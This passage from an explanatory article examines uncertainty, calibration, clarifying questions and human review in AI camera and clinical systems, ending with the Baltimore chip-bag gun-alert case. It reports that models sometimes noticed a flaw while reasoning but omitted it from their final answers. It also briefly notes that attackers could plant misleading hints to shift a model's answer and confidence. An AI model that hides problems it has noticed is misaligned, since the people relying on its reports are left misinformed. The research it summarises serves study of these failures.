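The threshold can stop working even if the clips stay the same. In the first section's example, "normal" had a probability of 62% at a temperature of 2. That is below the threshold of 0.70, so the clip gets both labels. If someone later lowers the temperature to 0.5, the probability rises to 88% and the clip gets only the label "normal", although the clip and the model are the same.

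Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect on eight small text-only models by varying the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights, which operators often reduce to save memory. They ran the models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, at a temperature of 0.5 with heavily compressed weights. Thresholds set under the same conditions gave an average coverage of 90.2%. Thresholds set under the other eleven combinations gave 63.9% on average, and 50.8% with the worst combination for each model.

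Coverage fell much less on some other tests, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting the drop. Using the highest threshold from all the combinations restored coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. A company that runs its own model can do this or keep its settings fixed. A company that rents a model may not know when the provider changes something, so it would have to keep checking coverage against newly labelled examples.

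### Dark pictures

A fixed threshold is safe only if the uncertainty score rises when the model becomes less reliable. Stated confidence should fall instead, but often doesn't. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now obsolete, on photos with increasing noise, blur and compression. The models gave a confidence with each answer. In one example, GPT-4V correctly named the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. When noise was added to the photo, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

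In general, accuracy fell faster than confidence as the pictures got worse, so calibration error rose. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about the most damaged pictures, which is the better response. The test sets were small, with 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 100 photos of food, each with four possible answers. Blur, glare and compression did little harm to accuracy, but severe darkness did. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-2B:

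| | Clear photos | Severe darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 22% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of average token probability | 0.92 | 0.62 |

In most conditions, token probabilities were far better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In severe darkness this advantage disappeared, and the average token probability fell by only 0.06 while accuracy fell by 0.77. Stated confidence averaged 87% in the dark, and the model wrote 90% in almost every case. Of the answers to the dark photos, 78% were wrong, but a company that accepted answers with at least 80% stated confidence would have kept most of them.

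Recalibrating on clear photos reduced calibration error under mild damage but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe darkness. The paper recommends checking an image's brightness and quality before giving it to the model. That is good advice for a night camera, although the experiment tested only two small models and used artificially darkened photos rather than infrared footage. Training a model to state its confidence may not help either, since Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence follows accuracy less closely on unfamiliar subjects.

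### Misleading hints

Text can also change a model's answer while the image stays the same. In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (2024, presented at EMNLP 2025), Dang, Gao and colleagues asked models questions about images, then repeated the questions with a false hint, such as a sentence giving a wrong option as the true answer. Across nine standard datasets, twelve open models dropped a right answer in 65% of cases.

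Dang and colleagues treat such a switch as a sign of uncertainty. Answers that were easy to overturn also tended to vary more under repeated sampling, so one misleading hint could replace many samples with less compute. But a model can also switch simply because it follows the hint. When the hint gave the right option, models that had been wrong adopted it 83% of the time.

The team next built a benchmark from questions that had misled at least six of the twelve models, and tested five closed models on it as well. Some of its hints were indirect, such as adding to a picture of a blue bus the statement that blue buses are rare in cities. Direct hints overturned an average of 67% of right answers and indirect ones 81%. These rates are high partly because the team chose questions that mislead models. GPT-4o did better than most, but direct hints overturned 27% of its right answers on the least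 misleading questions and 78% on the most misleading ones. Warning the models about false hints left the rate at about 70%.

The indirect hints resemble the household facts that a camera company might add to its prompt, such as "The owner works nights." That fact is useful if the adult at the back door is the owner, but if the adult is a burglar with a crowbar, a model that gives more weight to the text than to the picture may overlook the crowbar.

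Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples greatly reduced the problem. Direct hints then overturned only 7% of the open models' right answers and indirect ones 33%, and average calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.23. However, the models may also have learned to ignore good advice. On another benchmark, the fine-tuned models replaced a wrong answer after a correct hint only 16% of the time. The 83% figure comes from different datasets, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. A company that trained its model this way would have to check that the model still took true household facts into account.

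Dang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users seldom mislead a model on purpose. But a burglar has a reason to, and anyone who can influence what the model sees or reads may be able to change its confidence as well as its answer. Conformal prediction does not protect against this, because its guarantee assumes that new clips come from the same source as the calibration clips, and a burglar can choose what the camera records.

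## What should a system do with a case it cannot settle?

A clip is unsettled when its prediction set contains both "normal" and "anomalous", but the camera company still has to decide what to do with it. It can send an alert, stay silent or get more information first. Which information would help depends on why the clip is unsettled.

| Source of doubt | At the back door | Response |
|---|---|---|
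| Poor view | Rain on the lens hides what the adult is carrying | Check more frames, a second camera or a light |
| Missing context | Nothing in the input shows who lives there | Ask the household |
| Unknown rule | The son is home late, and the family may or may not want an alert | Ask the family what it wants |
| Missing knowledge | The model can't recognise a crowbar in infrared | Pass the clip to a stronger model or a person |

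A response to an unsettled case helps only if it addresses the reason the system couldn't settle it. When the reason is missing context, the reviewer has to be somebody who knows the household, because a company employee who watches the same clip would lack the same context.

### The price of each choice

Let p be the probability that a clip shows a real anomaly. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed anomaly costs 20 (earlier examples used 5) and a review costs 0.5. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then

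- silence: 20p
- alert: 1 − p
- review: 0.5

Staying silent has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.5/20 = 0.025, and sending an alert has the lowest when p is above 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Between those values, review has the lowest expected loss. A company without reviewers should send an alert whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If a false alarm costs F, a miss M and a review R, review is cheapest when

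R/M < p < 1 − R/F

No value of p satisfies this once R reaches FM/(F + M), which is 0.95 here. A message at 2 a.m. asking a sleeping owner "Is this you at the back door?" is about as disturbing as a false alarm, so R is about 1 and the company might as well send the alert. R is much lower for a question asked in the daytime.

Most clips fall well below these thresholds. If one clip in 1,000 shows a real anomaly and the probabilities are calibrated, the average p is 0.001, so at most 4% of clips can have a p of 0.025 or more.

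### Overconfidence at the edge of the range

In the earlier example of 100 homes with identical clips, 30 families would call the event anomalous, so p is 0.3. Reviewing all 100 clips costs 50, sending 100 alerts costs 70, and doing neither costs 600.

A model that gives "normal" 95% confidence puts p at 0.05. That is far too low, but it is still inside the range where the software orders reviews, so the overconfidence does no harm. A model that gives 98% confidence puts p at 0.02, so the software orders no reviews and the cost rises from 50 to 600. Expected calibration error differs little between the two models, at 0.25 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

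Errors in the other direction cost less. If the model's estimate of p were 0.6, the software would send 100 alerts and the cost would be 70. The company therefore needs its probabilities to be most accurate near 0.025, which is hard to check. Even in a sample of 1,000 labelled clips from a group in which 2.5% are anomalous, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.5%.

### Too few reviewers

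When reviewers can't watch every clip in the range, they should start with the clips where they save the most. The saving is the cost of the better alternative minus the cost of the review:

saving = min(20p, 1 − p) − 0.5

| p | Cost of silence | Cost of an alert | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 0.048 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
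| 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Review saves the most at a probability of about 4.8%, where staying silent and sending an alert have the same expected cost. It saves nothing at 50%, where entropy is highest, so a company that sends its highest-entropy clips to reviewers may be giving them the clips where they help least. ALARM's fixed rejection rate of 5% has a similar weakness, because it ignores what each error costs.

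A shortage of reviewers' time narrows the range, as a higher price per review would. If reviewers have time only for clips where a review saves at least 0.3, the range runs from 0.04 to 0.2.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer misses 10% of real anomalies, the expected cost of a review becomes 0.5 + 2p, and the range becomes 0.028 to 0.167. For the 100 back-door clips, a review would cost 1.1 per clip, so the company should skip it and send the alerts.

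### What an answer from the household is worth

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the software does. In the earlier example, asking about shift work changes p from 0.3 to 0.04 for the 50 homes with a shift worker and to 0.56 for the other 50.

Without reviewers, the software would now stay silent in the shift workers' homes and send alerts in the rest. The average loss would fall only from 0.70 to 0.62 per clip, because the software would still miss two anomalies by staying silent, at a loss of 20 each. If the loss for each miss were 5, the average would fall to 0.32.

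The whole saving comes from the shift workers' homes, where it is 0.16 per clip. A family with about 36 such clips a year would save nearly 6 a year from a single answer if the software stores it. But if the shift worker changes jobs, the software will go on ignoring the door, so the company should ask again from time to time. A stored list of when people come and go would also be very useful to a burglar.

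### Models seldom mention a hidden problem

None of this helps if the model doesn't raise the question. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 654 pictures, each with an instruction that looked reasonable but had a hidden flaw. The instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, could refer to several objects, relied on contradictory facts, or asked for something impossible or dangerous. One told the model to turn off "the computer" and store it away when there were several computers on the desk.

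The table shows how often three of the models identified the flaw. In the rows about questions, a relevant question counted as a success.

| Prompt | o3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31% | 35% | 22% |
| Told to be cautious and question requests | 46% | 51% | 23% |
| Allowed to ask a question | 33% | 58% | 53% |
| Required to ask a question | 95% | 96% | 63% |
| Asked directly about the type of flaw | 83% | 65% | 43% |

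Letting o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, ask questions helped it little because it asked in only 14% of cases, though 99% of the questions it did ask were relevant. InternVL2.5-8B, a much weaker model, asked in 91% of cases and scored 80%.

Sometimes a model noticed the flaw but left it out of its answer. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o identified 41% of the flaws while reasoning but only 18% in its final answers. Pramono and colleagues saw the same thing in videos with missing evidence. Yan and colleagues suspect that training models to comply with users causes this, though they did not test it. They extended the published version from six models to nine and reached the same conclusions.

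The 95% figures don't show that a model can tell a flawed instruction from a sound one, because all 654 cases had a flaw. A model that always asked about a possible problem could score well. On the direct questions, a model that always suspected a flaw would have scored 100%. If a camera company required its system to ask about every clip, families would get needless questions about empty driveways.

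### Learning when to ask

A fair test also needs cases where asking is unnecessary. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) pairs 266 questions whose answers depend on a fact outside the picture with 266 that need no clarification. One question in the first set is whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year. As with the back-door clip, the picture and the question are both clear, but the answer depends on something the picture doesn't show, in this case where the photographer was.

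Their system has one part that decides whether to ask, another that writes the question and a third that answers. They trained the second part with several rewards, including one that gave 0.5 points if the user's reply changed the final answer and −0.3 if it didn't. This reward is close to the principle that a question should be able to change the action, but it also favours questions whose replies turn a right answer into a wrong one.

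The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ClearVQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions that the team did not use for training.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.3% |
| Trained, asks every time | 20.5% |
| Trained, decides when to ask | 34.5% |
| Trained, with perfect decisions about when to ask | 41.8% |

Asking a clarifying question every time did worse than asking selectively, so needless questions may have spoiled some answers. But on ClearVQA the system judged correctly whether to ask only 53% of the time, compared with 70% on questions like those in its training data. Even when every decision was correct, most answers were wrong, so the questions themselves, or the model's use of the replies, were a larger problem. For example, when a driver asked whether driving in the left lane was allowed, the system asked if the road was two-way instead of which country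 the driver was in.

The first question brought most of the benefit, which suits a company that can expect a family to answer one question at most. However, no families took part. GPT-4o simulated the user and generated a plausible reply from the picture, which may not have matched the facts behind the reference answer. A real shift worker knows the true answer but may not bother to give it.

### Questions in the clinic

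Doctors face a similar choice between acting, asking and referring a patient to a colleague. Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, present BODHI, a method that builds this choice into a medical assistant. It works through prompts alone and takes two passes, according to The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*. In the first, the model estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, drafts one or two questions and notes any danger signs. In the second, it writes the reply in one of four styles, which Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* sets out in a grid:

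| | Routine case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Low confidence | Clarify and review | Escalate to a human expert |

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI on 200 written cases from the hard part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The share of GPT-4.1 mini's replies that contained suitable clarifying questions rose from 7.8% to 97.3%, and the model's overall quality score rose from 2.5% to 19.1%. For GPT-4o mini, that share rose from 0% to 73.5%, but the quality score rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Both models' communication scores fell by about 12 points.

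The experiment shows that a prompt can make a model ask questions, but the model asked in 97% of cases, so the result doesn't show that it can choose when to ask. The grid also relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence, and WorldVQA's results suggest that such estimates are often much too high. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of noisy and ambiguous medical questions, tested various instructions and concluded that models' lack of humility is a built-in bias that prompt wording can't easily remove. The two findings are compatible, because a model can ask many more questions without getting better at recognising which answers it doesn't know.

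### Two categories and a number

A system that can ask the owner a question can change its own input, which blurs the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that this division no longer suits interactive systems. They cite engineers who concluded that the labels only reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

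Their second objection is that researchers don't agree on what the terms mean. Suppose a model has only two theories left, that all clips of a certain kind are normal or that all are anomalous. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining theories, but almost zero if it means how many theories remain. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of many methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999.

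They propose that researchers work on three other things: detecting what the user has left out, asking follow-up questions, and explaining the remaining doubt in words. An explanation can include the competing possibilities, the reason for the doubt and what would resolve it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for the field to move from single questions to interactive agents, and describes the way uncertainty changes during an exchange as an unsolved problem.

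The objections are strongest against treating the two categories as fixed properties of a clip. The categories still work as a rough guide to action if the company states what it can change. In the back door case, "a fact the owner could supply" is a more useful label than "aleatoric".

Words are also more useful than a number to the person who gets the alert. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 to a generic "please consult a doctor" and 3 to an answer that names the source of the doubt. To get full marks, an answer must separate what is established from what is only possible, and propose a sensible next step where one would help. By that standard, "possible unusual activity" is a poor alert. A better one would be "An adult has opened the back door, but the face isn't visible. Are you expecting anyone?"

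But the software cannot apply the cost rule to an explanation without a number. "Probably normal" could mean 60% or 99%, and the software should request a review at 60% but not at 99%. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this, and recommend calibrated numbers when the recipient is another automated system. They also warn that an explanation may repeat a standard list of possibilities from the training data instead of accurately describing the model's uncertainty. Explanations are much harder to check than probabilities, which a company can compare with labelled clips.

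### A correct review that came to nothing

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of crisps in a 16-year-old student's hand. Reviewers had already recognised the mistake when armed police handcuffed the student and three friends.

The system used object detectors, not a multimodal language model. According to its maker's description, Omnilert's *The Science Behind Visual AI Weapon Detection*, one detector looks for a human body and a second looks for a gun near it. The software then follows the object across several frames. Such detectors usually produce a score, and the students allege in their lawsuit that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. They sued in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their allegations.

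If that rating was typical of the system's alerts, it can't have been a good estimate of the danger. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit cites a state inspector general's finding that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. Human review was the right response because real guns were so rare and missing one could have such serious consequences.

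Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

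The principal received the alert because the district also sent alerts and cancellations to administrators, for awareness only. School officials later said the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The lawsuit alleges that an automatic cancellation notice had gone to everyone who received the alert, and that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes later and forwarded a screenshot of the student.

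The cost rule assumed that a reviewer's verdict decides what happens next. If a share k of cancelled alerts still lead to a response, review costs 0.5 + k(1 − p). For the back-door clip, with p at 0.3, review costs more than an immediate alert once k is above 0.29. The cost of a false alarm is also much higher when police respond with guns drawn.

The district promised more training and told administrators to take concerns to its safety director. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* quotes a statement from Omnilert that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Software could enforce that more reliably than training. It could show alerts only to reviewers until they reach a verdict, but in this case that would have delayed the warning by about two minutes, a long time if the gun is real. Or it could send the warning at once and stamp "canceled" across the image if reviewers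 cancel the alert, so that anyone who later opened it or took a screenshot would see the verdict.
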